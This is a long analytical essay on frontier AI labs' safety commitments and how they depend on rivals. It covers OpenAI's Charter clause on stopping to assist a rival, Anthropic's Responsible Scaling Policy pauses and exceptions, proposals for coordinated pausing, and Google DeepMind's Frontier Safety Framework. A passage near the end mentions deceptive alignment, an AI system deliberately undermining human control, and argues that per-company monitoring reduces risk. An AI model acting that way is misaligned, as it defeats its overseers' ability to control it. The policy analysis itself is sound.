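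The problem would remain even if every developer made the same promise. Each could keep racing in good faith if it believed it was the careful one. Companies founded to build AI more responsibly than everyone else seem especially likely to believe this.

### Whether the trigger has been met

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of artificial superintelligence: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz discuss his post in a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation (quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*) and write that, under the Charter, OpenAI had arguably reached the point where it might give up the race and cooperate with its competitors.

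The post supports the timing part of the trigger, since it would be odd to say that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started while putting the chance of AGI within two years below one half. But the clause also requires a particular project that is careful and close to AGI, and the quoted sentence doesn't say that a rival is ahead.

Other remarks by Altman have the same gap. The Not For Private Gain letter quotes him as "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and as saying that AGI will probably arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Based on that forecast alone, the two-year condition wouldn't clearly hold until January 2027. If OpenAI expects to build AGI itself, that is also a reason to think the clause won't apply.

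The dispute therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI thinks of its rivals. The letter, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a planned restructuring of OpenAI, proposed asking the company whether it believes that no other frontier developer is aligned with its mission, and whether it thinks humanity would be in jeopardy if one of them built AGI first. If the answer to both is yes, the clause has no effect, however far ahead those developers get. If OpenAI thinks that even one of them is careful enough, it has to keep track of how close that developer is to AGI.

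The letter addresses two possible replies. OpenAI might say that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first. The signatories doubt this, citing reports of hurried safety testing and a broken promise to give 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to the team working on AGI safety. This is a fair challenge to OpenAI's view of itself, but it doesn't show that any other developer's record is good enough.

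OpenAI might also say that an American company has to build AGI before a Chinese one does. In that case, according to the letter, OpenAI could assist another American company. This answer is stronger because it accepts the concern about China and still leads to OpenAI assisting a competitor, as the Charter describes.

OpenAI could also reply that the two-year condition was only what a typical trigger "might be", and that the specifics were to come from separate agreements. As far as is publicly known, nobody has negotiated any. It could also say that no rival is ahead. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported that Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion, on par with OpenAI's. Valuations are a crude guide to who is closest to AGI, but if the two companies are roughly level, whether that reply works depends on which reading of "before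 we do" is right.

Public evidence makes it plausible that the timing condition has been met, but it does not prove that the whole clause has been triggered. Proving that would probably require OpenAI's cooperation.

### From the Microsoft deal to the 2025 restructuring

The promise became much more expensive to keep as OpenAI grew. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm to raise money. According to the Not For Private Gain letter, OpenAI said all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake.

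The Charter's "merge and assist" clause was already a source of conflict when Microsoft invested that year. Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, had argued for the clause, according to his notes as reported by Tech Brew, a business newsletter. According to the *New Yorker* account quoted by thezvi, Amodei put preserving the clause at the top of a ranked list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that a new provision let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

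If the account is right, an investor with a large financial stake could veto a merger, the fullest form of assistance. OpenAI could still have stopped competing or lent a rival its staff and computers. Amodei, one of the clause's early advocates, left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. He now runs Anthropic, which might ask OpenAI to honour the clause.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control over it. The proposal didn't mention the Charter. The letter points out that Altman had earlier described the freedom to stop competing and help another organisation as a benefit of nonprofit control.

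The two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the new public benefit corporation (PBC) will publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

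Observers disagree about how binding this makes the clause. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, says that the stop-and-assist commitment "remains binding". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which Whitmer co-wrote, counts the promise as renewed and quotes a Delaware official who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it says that the commitment would have to be in the corporation's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't there.

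The more cautious view fits the text better. California would have a straightforward complaint if OpenAI took the Charter down, but it would have a much harder time showing that OpenAI had broken the principle, because OpenAI itself interprets the condition that triggers it. A rival seeking the promised help would probably have an even weaker claim, because the agreement's terms apply only to the state and OpenAI.

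Another part of the agreement, which may matter more, requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If stopping to assist a rival counts as such an issue, the directors couldn't refuse on the grounds that it would ruin the investors. But OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of models, but that is a smaller step than helping a competitor.

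The nonprofit also has a large financial stake in OpenAI's success. Its 26 percent share of the company was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the nonprofit towards speed when caution would serve the public better. Keeping the promise to stop competing would be an extreme case of such caution.

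### "Our principles" and the clause's status in 2026

On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The statement does not include the stop-and-assist promise. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

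This is broader than the 2018 clause in one respect, because it doesn't require the other developers to be ahead or especially careful. It could therefore include a pause agreed among several evenly matched competitors, which is closer to what the assurance game calls for. But unlike the Charter's clause, it is an expectation rather than a commitment, with no trigger and no requirement that any developer give way to another.

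Desmarais reported the change under a heading saying that OpenAI will no longer step aside, which goes further than the document does. Altman doesn't withdraw the promise, mention the Charter or say whether the new principles replace it. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, and the agreement with California requires the company to keep it there. OpenAI therefore has two public statements of its principles, only one of which includes the promise. Altman committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the document's only explanation for omitting the promise is a general remark that OpenAI has become far more influential in recent years.

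In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI whether it remains committed to the promise and what steps, if any, it has taken to prepare for carrying it out. The group wanted the answers in OpenAI's first annual report on progress towards its mission, which was due soon after. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

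## 2023 to mid-2024: the first frameworks and a plan for joint pauses

Anthropic (2023) published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy applied to every model Anthropic built during an AI race, whereas OpenAI's Charter promised restraint at the end of the race, if a careful rival was about to win. The policy's condition for stopping concerned only Anthropic's own work.

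### A pause that did not depend on rivals

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, poses no risk of catastrophe, which Anthropic defined roughly as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. For each level, Anthropic must meet a standard for protecting the weights before training a model, and further requirements before anyone uses it.

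Anthropic wrote that its scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or to delay deploying them, whenever its ability to scale outstrips its ability to put the required safeguards in place.

The policy also schedules tests to detect dangerous capabilities before a model fully develops them. Anthropic would test for the next level's capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. The tests should trigger while a model is still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the level that Anthropic is worried about. A model that narrowly avoids triggering one test can be at most four times past the trigger point by the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for training that continues during testing.

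Anthropic stops training if a test triggers before the protection for the weights is ready. It can resume if it finds that the test was too cautious and writes a better one. Otherwise it has to define the next safety level and put the protection in place first. If the model has already crossed into the next level, Anthropic locks down the weights and senior staff consider deleting them. None of these steps depends on what other developers are doing.

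A footnote makes the exclusion of rivals explicit. Anthropic measured risk against a baseline without other advanced AI systems. A model could move down a level if defences against biological attack improved, for example, or if dangerous information became easier to find. But other companies' language models didn't count as a source of that information, and Anthropic's reason was "to avoid a 'race to the bottom'". It added that other models posing a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. This is a clear choice of absolute over marginal risk. (Anthropic took a different view in a footnote of October 2024.)

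Anthropic had therefore made an unconditional promise to be careful, which gives a rival a reason to be careful too in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This made the first promise more credible, since a company that would go bankrupt by pausing probably won't pause. But the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, so rivals couldn't count on the promise lasting. They could count on advance notice, because Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it.

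### The emergency exception

Anthropic did allow for one case in which another actor's behaviour might change its own. It "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless someone stopped it. AI would also have to be useful for stopping that actor. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments and would present its case publicly "to the extent possible".

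This clause lets Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in very narrow circumstances. Losing customers to a competitor with a poorly guarded chatbot would not trigger it. Nor would a competitor's dangerous model be enough, because the catastrophe must be imminent. The clause also requires that AI help with the defence, so Anthropic could not argue that it may as well add to a risk that already exists. It would need a reason to think that loosening its restrictions would make the world safer.

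But the wording leaves gaps. The rogue state is only an example, introduced by "such as", so other emergencies might qualify. Anthropic would decide whether one did, and "consultation" doesn't give governments a veto. The wording also sets no limit on the "substantial loosening". Anthropic might release a model to defenders before finishing its tests, or train a much more capable model without adequate security. Training such a model could easily backfire, because even the ASL-3 security standard aimed only to make theft expensive for states. A hostile state could be the first to benefit from a powerful model with weaker protection.

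Anthropic put the exception under the procedure for updating the policy, after a sentence saying that most updates would be incremental. The most natural reading is therefore that Anthropic was describing an unusual amendment it might make one day, not giving itself standing permission to ignore the rules. On this reading, the board would still have to approve the change.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week later when the group was still called ARC Evals, suggested a much broader exception. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it believed the risks from other actors' continued scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would first have to lobby hard for regulation, and it would have to keep working with governments on limits that bound everyone, including itself. Ordinary competitors could trigger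 this exception, since it doesn't require a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe.

METR attached an unusual condition to the clause, which would require a developer invoking it to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was no longer safe. The embarrassment of admitting this might discourage casual use. But METR did not include the public or other developers among those to be told, so rivals might not learn that the clause was in use or what they could do to bring the safeguards back.

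### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

The next two frameworks had no clause that depended on what competitors did. OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023. Under it, OpenAI would rate each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI described a pause as a last resort that might be necessary.

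The document mentions other companies only where OpenAI credits them for publishing similar policies and encourages the rest of the industry to do the same. It doesn't mention OpenAI's own promise to stop competing, although safety frameworks could easily interact with that promise, since a rival's framework would be an obvious place to look for evidence that the rival was "safety-conscious".

Rivals could still have influenced OpenAI's ratings. A model counted as low risk for biological weapons if it was about as useful as "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines. Anthropic had excluded other companies' models from its comparison in a footnote, but OpenAI didn't. Although the examples suggest that OpenAI didn't intend to count those models, its wording left room to argue that they counted. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee would make the final decision, which the board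 could reverse.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) followed on May 17. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. If a model triggered early warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or "implement additional protocols" such as more precise tests. The second option makes this a weaker promise to pause than Anthropic's, although the stated aim was to prevent a model from reaching a critical level without adequate security. The company called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

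Google DeepMind's framework depended mostly on the company's own models, but here too, rivals' conduct could matter indirectly. At the first level of deployment safeguards above the status quo, the company would apply "prevailing industry safeguards" where appropriate, a standard that would rise or fall with the industry's level of care. One biosecurity threshold also compared the help a model gives with "other means" of causing harm, without specifying whether those include other developers' models.

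Four days later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds, with no exception for cases where a competitor went ahead.

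The joint announcement at Seoul resembled the multilateral pledge in the race model by Han and his colleagues, but it lacked the features that made that pledge work. No company's promise depended on the others keeping theirs, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. Each company also chose its own thresholds, in some cases with advice from its government, so two companies with equally dangerous models could make opposite decisions and both comply. Most of the main competitors did state publicly that some models should not exist yet. That is a reasonable starting point for trust, but it is far from a two-thirds probability that a given rival will stop.

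### A plan for joint pauses

A more complete plan already existed. On September 30, 2023, eleven days after Anthropic's policy, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, asked what other developers should do when one of them discovers a dangerous capability. Both worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
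2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
5. The developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

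A pause would cover training, deployment and the publication of related research. Participating developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released. They cannot do this once anyone can download the weights, so they would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private.

The third step is a matching clause, under which rivals also stop when one company finds a dangerous capability. Under Anthropic's policy, the company that finds it stops alone and may lose its place in the race. If its rivals stop too, it keeps its place and has much less to lose from honest testing. Anthropic's policy included a small part of this idea. Once Anthropic had ASL-3 models, it would tell other developers about certain test results and threats, but they would not have to respond.

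Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who makes sure that developers comply.

| Version | Who checks | Cost of carrying on | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for everyone | Damages for breach of contract | The auditor |
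| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing gives the least assurance. Developers would publish their test results before deployment, so rivals would know about the danger and outsiders could press all of them to stop. But developers would have little reason to expect each other to pause, particularly if a model was very profitable, and even one that refused might cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett preferred all three other versions.

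Under a pausing agreement, developers would sign a contract to use outside testers, report failures to each other and pause together. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes. This comes closest to the pledge in Han's model, with a penalty that only signatories can incur. A developer could still choose to break the contract and pay the penalty, so it would have to be large. Alaga and Schuett suggested tying it to revenue. They doubted that developers would sign, and antitrust law might forbid the contract. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that July, could make pausing a condition of membership.

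Alaga and Schuett thought the mutual auditor version came closest to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. One organisation would run the same tests on every participant's models, notify the other participants if a model failed, and decide when work could resume. Developers would no longer have to rely on each other's claims. The auditor could also keep most of what it learned about their capabilities confidential, so checking need not make a close race more dangerous, although a notice of failure would still reveal that a developer had reached a dangerous level. Companies might hesitate to give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett expected them to insist that their main competitors join.

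With a legal requirement, a developer wouldn't need to trust its rivals' intentions, only the regulator's willingness to act. Alaga and Schuett wanted such a requirement eventually, but worried that legislation would take too long and that companies would lobby to weaken it.

All four versions share some problems. "Similar" models are hard to define, and a narrow definition would let most rivals continue. Nobody had agreed on how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause. Leading developers might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay their competitors, while a developer that was behind might want one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett hoped that the prospect of a shared pause would encourage companies to invest in safety and share what they learned. That prospect could equally encourage companies to train models to pass the tests, or not to look very hard for failures. An auditor with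 its own private tests would make this harder, but a scheme that relied on developers to report their own failures would be vulnerable to it.

Alaga and Schuett thought the worry that Chinese companies outside the scheme would catch up during an American pause was overblown, because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party made Chinese companies less keen to build frontier language models. The last reason now looks weak, since Chinese companies have since released some of the most capable models with downloadable weights. The first may still hold for a pause of a few weeks, but it would be much weaker if the missing safeguard needed years of research.

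Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence for the benefits of their proposal, but they cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies developing AGI should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement didn't mention pausing because of a rival's model, which is harder to ask of a company.

### Would one company pause alone?

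The people who promoted these policies in 2023 were more cautious about a company pausing alone than Anthropic's text might suggest. Paul Christiano, a researcher who did much of the intellectual work behind the policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023) that a policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if safeguards could not be ready in time. He thought a very good policy might cut risk tenfold if a developer implemented it effectively. But he doubted that every developer would adopt one voluntarily or accept adequate oversight, and he thought regulation was necessary. He did not predict that a company would stop while its competitors continued.

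Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had also helped to develop the idea. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development immediately, with regulation to enforce it. He supported responsible scaling policies as a compromise, because people who disagreed about the danger might still agree to pause under specified conditions. He was much less sure about partial pauses. If regulation had too many loopholes and relied on the honour system, people who worried about the risks might drop out of AI development while less worried people raced ahead. Karnofsky was discussing laws, but the same could happen if one careful company stopped alone. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

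Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, suggested in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies should make voluntary commitments first and that governments should then impose them on everyone. He thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies had accepted a standard and the other 20 percent were pressing ahead without it. A commenter replied that a company pausing until it believed things were safe would face "the exact same competitive pressures" as before, both against pausing and in favour of ending the pause early. Hubinger's plan answers this objection only if regulation arrives before the first costly pause.

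The sharpest criticism came from Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023) called METR's proposed exception the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead if the company considers itself good and fears what bad companies will do. He objected that every company considers itself good. He also doubted that having to tell the government would deter anyone, since the clause is meant for situations in which the government has failed to act. He thought the clause "kills commitments", but he was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

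Campos also objected that companies described dangerous capabilities without stating how much risk they would accept. This objection applies even without an exception. If a developer calls a disaster "unlikely", outsiders can't tell whether that means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, or whether a pause is due. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have the same difficulty.

His alternative was a conditional commitment. Each company would state which measures it considered sufficient and promise to follow them if all other companies above a certain size did too, with reliable enforcement and government approval. A company could sign first without the risk of acting alone, as states can with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Requiring every large company to join is demanding, however, because one refusal would release all the others. A threshold of several leading developers would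 be easier to reach but would leave some rivals free to race.

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, has since said that the idea of these policies was never to promise to "pause our AI development no matter what everyone else is doing", according to an interview quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *RSPs are pauses done right*. Another commenter replied by citing Anthropic's 2023 footnote. Both have a point, because they are describing different documents. METR's proposal, which credits Karnofsky for help with its framing, included a way for a developer to continue if others did, while Anthropic's policy had only the emergency exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

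Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies all wish they could go slowly and hurry only to beat each other, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025. That idea makes joint pauses attractive. If Karnofsky is right, the assurance game describes few companies, and reassurance about rivals would not be enough to slow the others. That would take penalties or laws, the parts of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that companies were least likely to accept.

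### Links to the earlier research

Some of the influence of earlier race research is easy to document. Alaga and Schuett cite *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, for the claim that commercial pressure might lead developers to cut corners on safety. They don't cite the 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, even though its account of the collective action problem is closer to their subject. Karnofsky and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, commented on Alaga and Schuett's draft.

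The companies credited other sources for their frameworks, and none of their acknowledgements mentions a race model. Anthropic credited Christiano and ARC Evals, and OpenAI acknowledged the responsible scaling policies that others had published. Google DeepMind referred to a wider discussion of "Responsible Capability Scaling", on which the British government had issued detailed guidance in October 2023, as Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues explain in *Responsible Scaling*. Anthropic's footnote uses the phrase "race to the bottom", as Askell and her co-authors had, but the footnote gives no source and the phrase is common in economics.

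People at all three companies very likely knew the argument that restraint depends on trust between rivals. Allan Dafoe, the lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, had moved to Google DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement of its framework. He and Christiano had contributed to a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks, which Alaga and Schuett used to define frontier models. Amanda Askell had moved to Anthropic by the time it published its policy, and Miles Brundage was still at OpenAI. No public evidence shows that any of them used the argument to draft a particular provision, and all three frameworks lacked the provision it most clearly supports, a promise to hold back when others do.

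## October 2024 to April 2026: Anthropic and Google DeepMind widen and narrow their conditions

The next two clauses about rivals also lacked that promise. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was careless. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on what other developers did. It removed that statement in September 2025 but added narrower conditions elsewhere.

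### Anthropic's 2024 footnote

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on October 15, 2024. Under it, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed protections called Required Safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use biological weapons had to meet the ASL-3 standard, which required withstanding persistent attempts at misuse and protecting the weights from most thieves other than determined states. If those protections weren't ready and no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights.

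The exception is in a footnote to the sentence on how Anthropic changes the policy. It applies if another developer passes a threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without measures equivalent to the Required Safeguards, and its actions therefore "pose a serious risk for the world". Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in making the case to the US government for regulation.

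This is much broader than the emergency exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

| | Emergency exception, 2023 | Footnote, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A clearly bad one, such as a rogue state | Anyone else in frontier AI |
| Trigger | Reckless scaling | Passing a threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| Severity | Global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Serious risk for the world |
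| Reason for loosening | AI can help to stop the bad actor | Anthropic would add little to the risk |
| Government's role | Anthropic consults it | Anthropic asks it to regulate |
| Explanation | Public, as far as possible | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk |

The most important change was in the reason Anthropic needed for loosening its restrictions. Under the 2023 policy it had to think that loosening them could help prevent a catastrophe, while under the 2024 policy it only had to think that this wouldn't make things much worse. The 2023 policy also excluded other companies' models when measuring risk, to avoid a race to the bottom. The 2024 policy no longer states this exclusion, but it still measures a model's help with weapons against the online resources of 2023. A rival's dangerous model therefore couldn't stop Anthropic's model from crossing the threshold, but it could reduce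 the safeguards Anthropic then had to apply.

Anthropic also assumed that its own contribution would be small whenever a rival was careless, but did not require itself to show this. The assumption is weakest when the trigger is a forecast. Suppose again that a poorly guarded model creates a risk of 1 in 100 per year if it is the only one available, but adds 1 in 1,000 if a similar one is already out. Suppose also that Anthropic thinks a careless rival is 70 percent likely to release such a model in three months and 30 percent likely not to release one that year. If Anthropic lowers its safeguards immediately, it adds a risk of about 1 in 190 over the year, more than five times what it would add if the rival's model were already out. More than half of that risk comes from the chance that the rival does not release its model that year. And if two developers had the same clause, each could loosen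 its safeguards because it expected the other to, which would make both forecasts come true.

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, thought the idea behind the footnote was fine but wanted Anthropic to distinguish between staying behind the frontier and trying to win the race. A developer that stays behind can reasonably argue that it adds little risk. But a careful developer trying to beat reckless ones should judge its choices by total risk, and accept substantial risk from its own models if that reduces the total. The footnote is based on the argument for staying behind but doesn't require Anthropic to do so. Anthropic could therefore point to a careless rival and lower the safeguards on a model far more capable than the rival's, which might add a lot of risk.

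### The promise to press for regulation

The promise to lobby the US government fits Anthropic's reasoning. If a careless rival makes Anthropic's safeguards nearly worthless, they regain their value only when the rival becomes careful too, which a government can require. The promise also gives Anthropic a reason not to loosen its safeguards, because it would have to admit how much risk AI systems, including its own, were creating.

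Anthropic might not have to do much to use the exception, however. METR's 2023 proposal would have required a developer to lobby hard for regulation before using such an exception, whereas Anthropic could loosen its safeguards first and lobby afterwards. Anthropic set no budget or deadline for the lobbying, and did not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival improved or Congress passed a law. American regulation might also do little about a careless developer in China. Anthropic also did not specify to whom it would acknowledge the risk. Stein-Perlman wanted the company to "sound the alarm", for instance by stating how many casualties per year it expected to cause.

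If Anthropic had used the exception, other developers would probably have learned of it. The footnote is attached to the rule on policy changes, so Anthropic would apparently have had to amend the policy, which still required the board's approval and advance publication.

Anthropic left the exception out of the policy's list of notable changes and introduced the new version as maintaining its commitment to adequate safeguards. This made the exception less conspicuous, so it probably didn't deter any careless rivals.

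The same footnote is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. By then it applied more broadly, because Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it described the old commitments as applying "without regard to" whether other frontier developers did the same. Williams and Freund (2026) disagree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, calling the footnote an "escape clause" that made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They fault the company for letting people believe that its promise to pause was binding. Anthropic's description fits the main text of the old policy, but the footnote clearly supports Williams and Freund.

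### Google DeepMind's public-goods argument

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on February 4, 2025. In the introduction, the company calls the safety of frontier AI "a global public good" and argues that some mitigations lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. It therefore presents these mitigations as recommendations to the whole industry. It adds that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

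Google DeepMind worried that a company could fully implement a safeguard and still achieve very little because other companies had not done the same. This differs slightly from the free-rider problem with public goods, where everyone is tempted to leave the work to others because they benefit whether or not they contribute.

Theft of model weights is the best example. A thief who has a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards, and which company the model came from makes little difference to the victims of an attack. If two companies have equally capable models and only one protects its weights well, the thief can steal the other's.

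Google DeepMind recommended security levels from a scale published by RAND, a research organisation. These were level 2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 3 for models that could, for example, double the pace of AI progress. For a model that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost, it recommended level 4, which is meant to resist theft by states. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far more powerful ones. But level 4 might slow the developer's research considerably, and Google DeepMind emphasised that the whole field had to adopt it.

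Google DeepMind announced the new version of its framework in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which calls security "a collective-action problem" and urges developers to work towards common standards. Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, helped lead the update, though the announcement doesn't identify who wrote the clause.

### When one company's security helps

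How far the argument holds depends on how thieves choose their targets. Suppose three companies have equally capable models. In a given year, a company that thieves target has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights with ordinary security and a 1 percent chance with strong security. These figures are invented. The table gives the chance that thieves steal at least one of the three models.

| Companies with strong security | Thieves target only the weakest company | Thieves target all three |
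|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 27% |
| One | 10% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 12% |
| Three | 1% | 3% |

Google DeepMind is right if thieves target only the weakest company. In that case, strong security reduces the risk to society only once every company has it. For companies that care about the risk, deciding whether to adopt strong security is an assurance game.

If thieves target all three companies, each one that improves its security makes society safer, whatever the others do. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and one in which thieves target only the weakest company. A well-informed state might look for the weakest company or attack several at once, while a dishonest employee can steal only from their own employer.

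The argument also requires the models to be roughly equal. If one company is well ahead, nobody can steal an equivalent model elsewhere, so its security protects society even if all its rivals have poor security. Google DeepMind's 2025 clause makes no exception for a developer in the lead.

### Where the argument fails

The argument is much weaker for safeguards that stop people from misusing a company's own product. If Google's model refuses to help with a biological weapon, a determined attacker may switch to another company's model, so competitors' safeguards still matter. But some attackers won't switch, because they may not know which model has weaker safeguards, or the other model may be worse at the task. In the example where a second poorly guarded model adds a tenth as much risk as the first, Google would prevent that tenth by guarding its own model well, even if nobody else did.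 Google DeepMind's announcement reflects this difference by making the collective-action argument about security and not about safeguards against misuse.

Version 2.0 also applies the reasoning to deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google DeepMind wrote that reducing this risk effectively requires safeguards on every system with critical capabilities. One uncontrolled system could indeed do great harm while all the others were safe. But a company that monitors its own models reduces the total risk even if no other company does, because each company's models are a separate source of danger, as in the last column of the table. Theft is different because a thief can choose the company with the weakest security.

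Testing doesn't fit the argument well either, because a company that tests its models for dangerous capabilities learns something useful about them even if its rivals don't test theirs.

Google DeepMind's clause was therefore broader than the reasoning behind it. The reasoning concerned "certain mitigations", but the condition applied to "the protocols described in this Framework", which include testing and product safeguards. Read literally, the clause allowed the company to stop testing its models if other companies hadn't started testing theirs.

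### What changed in versions 3.0 and 3.1

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on September 22, keeps most of the passage on public goods. It still argues that the company's adoption of certain mitigations would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, but it no longer says that adoption "may depend" on those organisations. Version 3.1 (2026), published on April 17, has the same passage.

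The change removed the general condition, but rivals' conduct still affects more specific decisions, in some cases more than before. In version 2.0, the description of the review of safeguards against misuse listed factors such as the likelihood and consequences of misuse, but did not mention other companies. In version 3.0, reviewers may also consider the capabilities and mitigations of other public models. Google DeepMind reasons that if another company's model is equally dangerous and has less effective safeguards, releasing its own is "less likely to materially increase risk". The company thus added a condition about rivals to its rules on misuse, the area where its public-goods argument is weakest.

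It also changed the grounds for lowering its recommended security levels. Under version 2.0, it might lower them if a model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks", since those models were evidence that the capability was not very dangerous. Version 3.0 instead compares the model with publicly available models that have weaker security, whether or not they have proved harmless, which makes a rival's weaker security a reason in itself.

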